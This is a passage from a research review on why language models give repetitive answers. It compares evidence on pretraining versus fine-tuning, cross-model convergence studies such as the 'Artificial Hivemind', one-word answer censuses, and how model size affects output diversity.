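| Summaries | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Wins against reference summaries, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR: Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% and 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail: news | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% and 50% |
| XSum: news | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% and 74% |

In summaries of Reddit posts, removing the reasoning restored most of the lost diversity. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may be partly errors. The conclusion is better supported for stories and general requests, where diversity barely rose. The test covers only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning itself was varied.

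### The case for pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn their narrow preferences in pretraining, and that later stages reveal and strengthen them. They first compared the stages of four models on 100 open-ended prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection. Each model answered every prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the mean cosine similarity of the answers, so higher values mean less diversity. The last column converts similarity to distance and shows how much of that distance disappeared at DPO.

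| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Distance lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 13% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 33% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 32% |

Fortier and colleagues describe convergence as already strong after SFT, which fits Olmo better than Tulu. Tulu 3 8B scored 0.706 after SFT, close to the baseline of 0.70 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, also with an OpenAI embedding model. DPO then removed a third of the remaining distance.

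Preference training and RL made answers more similar overall, but the prompts with the most repetitive answers after SFT generally remained the most repetitive, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between stages. The comparison omits the base models because they do not reliably answer requests, so it cannot show how much SFT contributed to the similarity.

### Teaching a base model to write metaphors

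To study SFT directly, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and they left out images likely to influence the model's metaphors about those topics. They then sampled 100 metaphors about each topic.

Most topics still had a clear favourite image. When the researchers trained all the model's weights, 57% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, and 79% of those for nostalgia compared it to a photograph. The most common image reached only 31% for language, 30% for hope and 20% for doubt. The training examples didn't supply these images, so the preferences probably came from pretraining. They were also weaker than in the finished assistants that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, where about 80% of answers about time mentioned a river.

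The next experiment used training to add one metaphor per topic, with the same prompt in training and testing. The main version used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. After training, the new metaphor's image made up 48–92% of the answers if it was the topic's most common image, but only 1–12% if it was the sixth most common. Deliberately implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not become common in the answers.

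Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, and that more varied SFT data might therefore not help much. However, the food metaphors did change the answers. When the researchers trained all the weights, the share of the most common image fell on every topic:

| Topic | Most common image | Before adding a food metaphor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river | 57% | 39% |
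| Nostalgia | photograph | 79% | 32% |
| Language | map | 31% | 18% |
| Hope | seed | 30% | 26% |
| Doubt | shadow | 20% | 16% |

With 100 samples per topic, the small falls for hope and doubt could be chance, but the fall for nostalgia is far too large to be. One unusual example apparently made the model use its most common image less often, even though the model did not copy the example. With LoRA, the average share of the top image across topics fell less, from 39% to 32%.

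Five to seven copies of the implausible time metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, whereas a plausible image needed only one. Pretraining therefore affects how easily a model learns a new image, but does not prevent it from learning one.

### Convergence in base models

Fortier and colleagues also prompted three base models without any fine-tuning. When the prompt simply introduced a metaphor and left it unfinished, the completions were fairly varied. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." to the beginning made them much more alike. These were the most common images with that addition:

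| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This resembles the invented example at the start of the section, because a base model can have a narrow set of answers for one context and a wide set for another. Karouzos and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues both cite related work by Yun and colleagues, who found that chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, reduce diversity. Some of an assistant's narrowness may therefore depend on the format of the conversation.

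The examples in a prompt also affect diversity. When the prompt contained three familiar metaphors, 82% of Llama's time metaphors used a river. When it contained three less conventional ones, only 27% did, and 71% used one of 26 images other than a river or a thief. A few lines of text can therefore greatly weaken the base model's concentration on rivers.

Even if these preferences come from pretraining, their original source is unclear. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining data in detail, but they found in a preliminary check that how often an image appears in the data could not by itself predict convergence. They suggest that Qwen3 may have converged more readily because its pretraining data contained more assistant-like text. If so, some convergence in base models could come from the output of earlier assistants.

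### Base models compared with their training data

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested whether base models generate less varied text than they were trained on. In their main experiment, they gave each model the first three tokens of passages from its training data and compared the next two tokens it generated with those in the original passages.

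A simple count of different continuations would also reflect how varied the openings were. Wu and Farnia therefore divide the Vendi Score of the openings paired with their continuations by the Vendi Score of the openings alone. Two pairs count as similar only if both their openings and their continuations are similar. The table gives the results for 20,000 passages, with the difference from the training text in brackets:

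| Model | Training text | Most probable token | Top-p of 0.9 | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 338.6 | 218.9 (−35%) | 287.3 (−15%) | 297.3 (−12%) |
| Pythia 1B | 262.6 | 176.4 (−33%) | 232.2 (−12%) | 241.8 (−8%) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260.0 | 179.4 (−31%) | 229.6 (−12%) | 238.5 (−8%) |

The last column, which shows sampling from the full distribution, is the fairest test, because always choosing the most probable token or using top-p removes variety by design. The gap there was still 8–12%. Wu and Farnia also found a substantial gap for the larger OLMo-3-7B.

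The gap was smaller when the model had more context. With openings of 32 tokens and continuations of 64, OLMo 1B's output scored 4% below the training text. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 62% loss at SFT in Olmo 3, which was measured differently and on repeated answers to the same prompts. The percentages support the idea that some narrowing happens before post-training, but not that most of it does.

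### How fine-tuned models use their uncertainty

The randomness of a model's tokens, measured as entropy, can fall without an equal fall in the variety of its ideas. Entropy can be the same when a model chooses between "big" and "large" as when it chooses between "river" and "thief", but only the second choice changes the idea.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, study this relationship. They divide the total entropy of an output, given prompt X, into uncertainty about its length N and uncertainty about its content Y:

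H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

The entropy rate is the content entropy of outputs of a given length divided by that length. For example, if 20-token outputs have a content entropy of 14, the entropy rate is 0.7 per token, which corresponds to e^0.7 = 2.0 effective choices per token.

Across sentence completion, maths, coding and stories, fine-tuning generally lowered uncertainty. Longer outputs from base models often had a lower entropy rate (less uncertainty per token), which suggests that they became repetitive. In fine-tuned models, the entropy rate more often stayed the same or rose with length.

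Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning nearly tripled the correlation between entropy rate and semantic diversity, controlling for model family, task, prompt and output length. They conclude that fine-tuned models convert token-level uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently. A drop in entropy is therefore a poor estimate of how many ideas a model has lost. The answers aren't necessarily more diverse overall, because a model can use its uncertainty efficiently but have very little of it.

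Fine-tuned models often write longer answers, so comparisons of their diversity need to control for length. Karouzos and colleagues say that length does not explain their results, but they averaged answer length across all 13 models for each task. This compares tasks, so it cannot rule out that length differences between models on the same task affected the results.

### Revealed or introduced?

If SFT only revealed a narrowness fixed in pretraining, the choice of SFT data should make little difference. Instruct's SFT data, however, restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost at SFT. The share varied widely between tasks:

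| Tasks | Share of the lost diversity restored |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), predicting a program's output, algebra and geometry | 79–89% |
| Three kinds of summary | 53–71% |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 40% |
| Alpaca, stories and PRISM | 12–16% |
| Two sets of Python problems | 1–14% |
| IFEval (rules about format) and WildBench | −12% and −18% |

The recovery is evidence against a strict version of the pretraining account, but mainly for questions with a correct answer. On the four open-ended tasks, Instruct regained at most 16%, and on WildBench it became even less diverse. This fits the pretraining account for metaphors and stories. It would also fit the opposite account if the GPT models that supplied some of Instruct's examples were repetitive, because more teachers add little variety when they give similar answers.

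On the two summary tasks, the recovery may come from leaving out the reasoning rather than from broader data. Switching off Think's reasoning after SFT, without any further training, gave a distance of 0.293 on Reddit posts and 0.249 on CNN/DailyMail articles, compared with 0.268 and 0.223 for Instruct. Leaving out the reasoning cannot explain the recovery on TruthfulQA, where Think scored 0.106 without reasoning and Instruct scored 0.327.

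The repeated metaphor is more direct evidence that SFT can introduce a preference. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a strong test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their SFT data. The amount of repetition is also hard to compare with ordinary training. Seven copies among about 1,000 examples is 0.7% of the data, equivalent to about 16,000 of Think's 2.3 million examples. SFT data is unlikely to contain that many metaphors comparing time to the same thing, though a general habit, such as a common way to open a story, could easily be that frequent.

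Training can also change which answer dominates. With the assistant-like opening, the Olmo 3 7B base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues' sample answers from the same model after SFT, DPO and RL all compare time to a river. The prompts were not identical, and a base model may have several strong preferences that appear in different contexts. Still, post-training must at least influence which preference users see. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human answers brought models close to human levels of repetition, which suggests that the training examples also affect how strong a preference becomes.

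A combination of the two accounts fits the evidence better than either alone. Pretraining gives a model strong preferences in some contexts, and SFT makes those contexts the default and strengthens or weakens the preferences. DPO can then narrow the range of answers further, by a third in the Tulu models but less in Olmo 3.

A more decisive experiment would fine-tune the same base model on two sets of answers to the same prompts, one written by a single model and the other by many people. The two sets would need to be similar in length and format, and researchers would have to test the base model with an assistant-like prompt before fine-tuning. If the narrowness comes mainly from pretraining, both versions should converge on similar answers to about the same degree. If it comes mainly from the SFT data, the version trained on human answers should remain much more varied than the other.

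## Whether different models give the same answers

A user who is tired of river metaphors can switch to another model, but this helps only if the other model tends to give different answers. In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models differ in this way on real requests, and called their finding the "Artificial Hivemind". Their study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

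### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 with many acceptable answers. These became a dataset called Infinity-Chat. More than half are requests for creative writing, and 15% are requests for ideas. For the main experiment, 25 models each answered 100 of these queries 50 times, producing 125,000 answers. Jiang and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity of the answers with an OpenAI embedding model.

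Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 with a Qwen model from Alibaba and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

Some answers also shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two Qwen models produced the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" for a social media page about success and wealth, but because they share a developer, this match is weak evidence of agreement between developers.

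The best-known example is Jiang and colleagues' chart of 1,250 metaphors about time. They reduced each metaphor's embedding to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The chart seemed to show a large group of river metaphors and a smaller group about weaving.

They also picked out the 50 answers to each query that were most similar to each other and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about 8 models.

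### One dominant image and a long tail

In a re-examination published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 750 answers about time and found one dominant image, the river, and many rarer ones instead of two clusters. The weaver was only the fourth most common image.

Because those answers came from newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The chart shows two groups partly because it reduces the embeddings to two coordinates. In the newer answers, two coordinates captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering methods that used more of the detail in the original embeddings found 4, 5 and more than 40 clusters, so the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of ideas.

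The correction makes the answers about time look more repetitive in one respect, since one image dominates rather than two. But time was also the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, as measured by the average similarity of answers from the same model. The other topics included love, food and the internet. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that a language model could assign to an idea.

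### How similar are answers with different ideas?

The second criticism is that the 0.8 threshold lacks a suitable baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, and 99.95% of such pairs are below 0.8. This comparison sets a very low bar, because a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the air have almost nothing in common.
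2. Answers to the same prompt are much closer even when they express different ideas. The median similarity between ideas was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when Schaeffer and colleagues used clusters of embeddings instead.
3. Many of these pairs also exceed 0.8: 20% of those sorted by the language model and 32% of those sorted by clustering. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore pass the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence.
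4. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. This is 3.1 times the first figure and 1.9 times the second.

The original answers were therefore more similar than answers expressing different ideas would be, but the difference is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. The size of this difference is uncertain. The 61.2% comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase diversity, and the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs in their text, but their chart's caption refers to the average similarity for each prompt. If the figure describes averages, the two ratios aren't directly comparable.

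The 61.2% figure also describes repetition within single models, so the remaining evidence is mainly about that kind of repetition. The evidence for agreement between models is weaker. Average similarity between models starts at 0.71, about the level for two different ideas, and only the pairs of models near 0.82 are clearly above that level. This comparison is rough because the two studies used partly different prompts and models.

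The count of models among the 50 most similar answers has a similar problem. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 21.9 of them. The observed count of 8 lies between that and the 1 expected if the models were completely distinct, but nobody has measured the count for 25 writers known to be varied.

Jiang and colleagues have since changed some of their wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier version, in which the metaphors "form just two primary clusters". The chart's caption now says "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still says "two primary visual clusters". Jiang and colleagues also now describe the answers to unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". They previously called for solutions "at the model training level", but now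 call decoding methods "an important part of the solution" alongside training. The results that the critics quote, including the 79%, are the same in both versions.

### The missing human comparison

Neither study measured how much people's answers vary. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested in its announcement of the award that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different answers. But they might also compare time to a river, since the image goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that favour this image could be repeating a human habit rather than narrowing the range of answers.

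To find out whether models are narrower than people, researchers would need to give the same prompts to many people and compare how often each group chooses its most common idea. Each person would give one answer, so for a fair comparison researchers would draw one answer at random from each model and repeat the draw many times. If 80% of people also chose a river, the models would be no narrower than people on that prompt, but if only 30% did, the models would be much narrower.

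Collecting answers from people is difficult because they may ask a chatbot to answer for them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but did not use the results because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions. A larger study would have to verify who wrote each answer, or use answers that people wrote before chatbots existed.

### One-word answers from 105 models

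In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick any word at all. Each model received each prompt eight times. The answers were single words, so Parikh could count exact matches without embeddings or a judge.

The models named an oak in 95% of their answers about trees and a hammer in 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 prompts, one word made up at least 80% of all answers, and the median share of the most common word was 58%. Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. When the models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

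The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement. Without the limit, about 95% of answers were still oak, although the most common choice of painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

Models that avoided the most common answer often chose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison. Even when Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, they mostly named durian (44%) or rambutan (34%).

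Parikh compared 20 categories with a study in which people, mostly American students around 2004, listed examples of each category. The comparison uses only each person's first example.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "United States" as a country | 0.2% | 66% |
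| Effective number of answers, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were a clear exception, because most of the students named their own country, while the models divided their answers among Japan, France, Canada and others.

The effective numbers exaggerate the gap because Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer. If every model answered "oak" 60% of the time and "maple" 40% of the time, the effective number would be 1, although a random answer from each model would give about 2. The first row of the table doesn't have this problem, because drawing one random answer per model gives the same expected share as pooling all their answers.

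The two groups are not fully comparable. The people listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one, and students at American universities are not a broad sample of people. Still, a gap of 69% to 36% is strong evidence that models agree with each other more than people do on simple choices. It doesn't show that they would agree as much on the plot of a story, which involves many choices.

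### How much human writing models cover

Longer texts need a looser definition of a match. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how many texts in a human sample had a similar text by a model. They embedded all the texts and drew a sphere around each human one. Every sphere had the same radius, the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. A human text counted as covered if at least one model text fell inside its sphere.

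For comparison, they repeated the calculation with a second human sample of the same size in place of the model texts. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two temperatures.

| Task | Covered by other people | Covered by a model, average | Covered by a model, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.889 | 0.352 | 0.622 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.894 | 0.386 | 0.666 |
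| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.885 | 0.467 | 0.553 |

On average, a model's stories came close to 47% of the human fan fiction, while another set of human stories came close to 89%. About 97% of the models' stories fell inside at least one human sphere, compared with 90% of the second human sample. The models' stories mostly resembled typical human stories and missed the unusual ones.

When a second and third model's stories were added to the first's, each new model brought a smaller gain in the number of human texts covered, which suggests that the models' ranges of stories overlap. The combined collection still covered fewer human texts than a single human sample did, even though it contained more stories.

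Yang and colleagues also compared the human passages that one Qwen model covered with those it missed. The covered passages had more dialogue and more characters and places from the Harry Potter books, while the missed ones more often had sentence fragments and characters from outside the Harry Potter world.

Some of these differences may come from how the texts were collected. The models wrote complete stories of 200 to 250 words on request, while the human texts of the same length came from an online archive and were written for other fans. A fragment may be normal in such an archive but unlikely in reply to a request for a whole story. The other two tasks allow a better comparison because people and models did the same kind of exercise, and the gap was at least as large.

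A covered human text can also differ in plot from its nearest model text. Two people and two language models compared a sample of covered human texts with their nearest model texts and judged the events clearly similar in only 32% of cases on average. The figure was 42% for human texts and their nearest human neighbours. The coverage score therefore measures similarity of theme and setting more than similarity of plot, which the earlier comparison of human and model stories examined.

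### Similar meaning, different form

Models' answers can also be alike in one respect and differ in another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) compared answers using 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

As a first check of what embeddings capture, eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, judging similarity of meaning and of form separately. Embeddings of whole answers had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. A method that used the same embedding model but matched individual sentences reached 0.606. For form, the correlation with whole-answer embeddings was 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

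Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models, for 279 prompts. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs drawn across all models and prompts. They combined the three distances into a score:

N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905. The last column of the table gives a simpler ratio calculated from the same distances.

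| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random | N | Different ÷ same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 1.7 |
| Matched sentences | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | 1.2 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | 1.1 |
| Standard closing lines | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 | 3.0 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude from N that models say similar things in different words. But N uses random pairs as a reference, and these mostly answer unrelated prompts, so a measure that responds strongly to topic will tend to have a high N. By the simpler ratio, models differ more in their embeddings than in their word sequences. The ratio is also flawed, because the distance for word sequences cannot exceed 1 and is already 0.837 within a single model. Whether models differ more in meaning or in wording therefore depends on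 the scale used. Closing lines distinguish the models on either scale.

The choice of measure also affects whether models appear to be becoming more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 by measuring the distance between the embeddings of answers from different companies' models. This distance fell from about 0.50 to under 0.40 when models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat prompts.

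In a smaller set of 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026, Qiu and colleagues also found that the distance between models' embeddings fell by 10%, but the distance between matched sentences rose by 9.6% and differences in closing lines more than doubled. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Newer models in this set therefore repeat themselves more, but they became more like each other only on some measures.

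### Why models might agree

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data or train on text from other models, but they did not test either idea. Later studies have tested some explanations and left others open:

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Models choose the most common words | Tested, and explains little |
| Models learn the same preferences in pretraining | Partly tested, with support from several base models |
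| Similar post-training strengthens the same preferences | Partly tested, by comparing training stages |
| Models learn from each other's output | No controlled test |
| Reward models share the same tastes | No training experiment |

Parikh tested whether word frequency explains the models' favourite answers. Among the models' answers to each prompt, the favourite was the most common word in English for only 14 of the 96 prompts. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", for example, but made up only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. If the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the favourite answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

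The evidence for pretraining is stronger. Fortier and colleagues gave an assistant-like opening to three base models from different developers, and all three used the same images most often for doubt and language. Parikh found a similar pattern by examining probabilities directly. Given about six of the most popular answers in each category, base models ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Neither study traced these patterns to particular training texts. They could come from human writing that all developers use, or from earlier assistants' output on the web.

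Post-training then makes the shared preferences more visible. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1, the share of answers that matched the overall favourite was 23% for the base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training. Some of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer questions. With longer answers, Qiu and colleagues saw a large change at a later stage, as the distance between the embeddings of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 answers fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. The Allen Institute for AI made both models, so common methods or data may account for part of the drop.

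Later training can weaken a model's agreement with other models as well as strengthen it, even without a new base model. DeepSeek made V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base model, but their favourite answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. V3.2 gave many more unusual answers, mainly because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, could spread a model's most frequent answers to other companies' models. Developers do use such data, as with Olmo 3, but the evidence that this makes models agree is indirect. In Parikh's census, the closest match for 56 of 93 models was in the same family, compared with about 43 expected from how often each model gives common or rare answers. Models in the same family may share training data, but they often share a base model and training methods too. Patel and colleagues compared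 only models from different companies, which reduces this problem but can't rule out distillation between companies.

A model's preference for a particular word may come from its fine-tuning data. The Olmo 3.1 base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. The fine-tuning data included examples of a simulated tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. This is only a correlation, and later training stages reduced the word's share to 2%.

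Like shared training data, similar reward models could lead different companies' models to give similar answers, because training pushes each model towards the kind of answer its reward model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model might therefore score one answer above others that people consider just as good. But correlations usually fall when the ratings cover a narrower range, even if the reward model is no worse at judging those answers. The study also did not train models with different rewards to see whether their answers became less similar.

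## Smaller and larger models compared

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how a model's size affects the diversity of its output. Size here means the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, so a 2B model has 2 billion. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models often give fewer different answers than smaller ones in the same family, while Shypula and colleagues found that larger models have higher effective semantic diversity.

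### All answers or only the good ones

NoveltyBench counts the different answers out of ten, however good or bad they are. Its utility score also takes quality into account.

| Model | Utility | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
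| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

In the Gemma 2 family, the number of distinct answers falls by almost half from the smallest model to the largest, mostly between 2B and 9B. The trend is less regular in the Llama models, where the 8B model gives slightly more distinct answers than the 3B, and the 405B gives more than the 70B. But these models come from three releases, and within both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, the larger model gives fewer distinct answers.

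Companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, but the cheaper versions do not always give more varied answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more different answers on average than Gemini 2.0 Pro (2.81 versus 2.25), while GPT-4o mini gave fewer than GPT-4o (2.65 versus 2.88).

Shypula and colleagues compared 7B and 8B Llama-based models with 70B models that had the same kind of training. They used their programming tasks and 100 story prompts. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, and a positive value means the larger model scored higher.

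| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | +0.12 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Lexical diversity | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |

Larger models wrote stories that were slightly more alike but better, so they scored lower on diversity alone and higher when the measure included quality. The formula for stories also gives quality a lot of weight.

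Most of these effects are small, and they depend on training. The advantage of larger models in effective diversity was greatest for stories by base models, where the smaller model struggled to write anything usable. It was 3.35 standard deviations there, but only 0.42 for stories by post-trained models. For programs by preference-tuned models, it was 0.20 and not statistically significant.

Quality doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Gemma 2's utility also falls with size. The 2B model's answers were apparently good enough for their variety to outweigh any loss of quality, unlike those of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks probably matter too, because a small model can easily name an African capital, but a single mistake can stop a program from running. Shypula and colleagues' size comparison also has no models below 7B, which gave the most varied answers on NoveltyBench.

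The result also depends on how many answers a user wants. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models had higher utility when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as the user's patience for more answers increased.

Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B write one story for each of many prompts. Lexical diversity rose steadily with model size, semantic diversity stayed about the same, and syntactic diversity peaked at 7B. Shypula and colleagues found a small drop in lexical diversity in larger models, but they compared stories written for the same prompt, so the two findings are compatible. A larger model may use a wider vocabulary across prompts and still use similar words each time it answers a given prompt.

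### Medium-sized models

If variety falls with size while quality rises, a medium-sized model might offer the best combination. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, using 18 open models from 0.6B to 72B parameters. They asked each model to list every answer it could think of and repeated the request until they had 50 answers per prompt. They took the classifier and the quality score from NoveltyBench.

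Diversity coverage adds up the quality scores of all the different answers and divides by the highest possible total. For 50 answers scored out of 10, that total is 500. Coverage would be 24% (120/500) for either 40 different answers scoring 3 points each or 24 different answers scoring 5 points each.

On NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts, the number of different answers fell with size and quality rose. Llama 8B and Qwen 14B had higher coverage than much smaller or larger models. The results for 200 real user requests were less regular:

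| Family, smallest to largest | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | 20.8 to 16.4 | 2.4 to 4.2 | 70B (12.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3, 0.6B to 72B | 31.4 to 25.2 | 3.0 to 4.5 | 14B (20.4%) |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 31.5 to 29.2 | 3.3 to 4.3 | 12B (23.4%) |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | 42.6 to 30.4 | 3.0 to 4.3 | 1B (23.8%) |

In every family, the largest model gave fewer different answers than the smallest, but better ones. A medium-sized model had the highest coverage in only two families. Of all 18 models, one of the smallest, OLMo 2 1B, had the highest coverage, twice that of Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of family mattered more than size.

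Many weak answers can also earn the same coverage score as fewer good ones. OLMo 2 32B scored 23.2%, almost the same as the 1B model, though it gave 12 fewer different answers of much higher quality. Its quality scores also varied more, so a user who only keeps answers rated 7 or higher would probably get more from the 32B model. The models gave their answers in lists, where each answer can depend on the earlier ones, so these results don't show how much independent answers would vary.

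### Diversity per parameter

Small models are cheaper to run, which matters when generating thousands of different programs as training data. Using 32 programs per prompt, Shypula and colleagues found that models as small as 0.5B parameters often had the highest effective semantic diversity per parameter.

Dividing by parameter count almost guarantees this result. Effective semantic diversity cannot exceed 1, the score when all 32 programs are valid and different, so a 70B model can score at most 1/70 = 0.014 per billion parameters. A 0.5B model would match that by producing one distinct valid program in every 140 attempts. The 70B model would rank higher only if its raw score were more than 140 times the 0.5B model's.

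A fair test would give both models the same amount of computation. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so a 0.5B model could write about 4,480 programs with the computation a 70B model uses to write 32 of the same length. Researchers would then count the different valid programs from each model at several levels of computation, because a model eventually stops producing new ones.

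In this invented example, 90% of the 70B model's programs are valid, and they are spread evenly over 500 possible behaviours. Only 10% of the 0.5B model's programs are valid, and they are spread over 50 behaviours.

| Computation | 70B model: programs written | 70B model: different valid programs | 0.5B model: programs written | 0.5B model: different valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 32 | 28 | 4,480 | 50 |
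| 10 units | 320 | 219 | 44,800 | 50 |

The small model is the better choice for the smaller budget but the worse one for the larger. With 32 programs from each model, the small model's score per parameter would be about 15 times the large model's, which would not show this reversal. Shypula and colleagues say that further work should check whether some models run out of unique programs sooner than others.

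The test should include the effort of checking the outputs. A computer can easily run 44,800 programs, but nobody wants to read 44,800 stories to find the good ones. Total parameter counts can also be misleading, since some models use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest Qwen3.8 model, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion per token.

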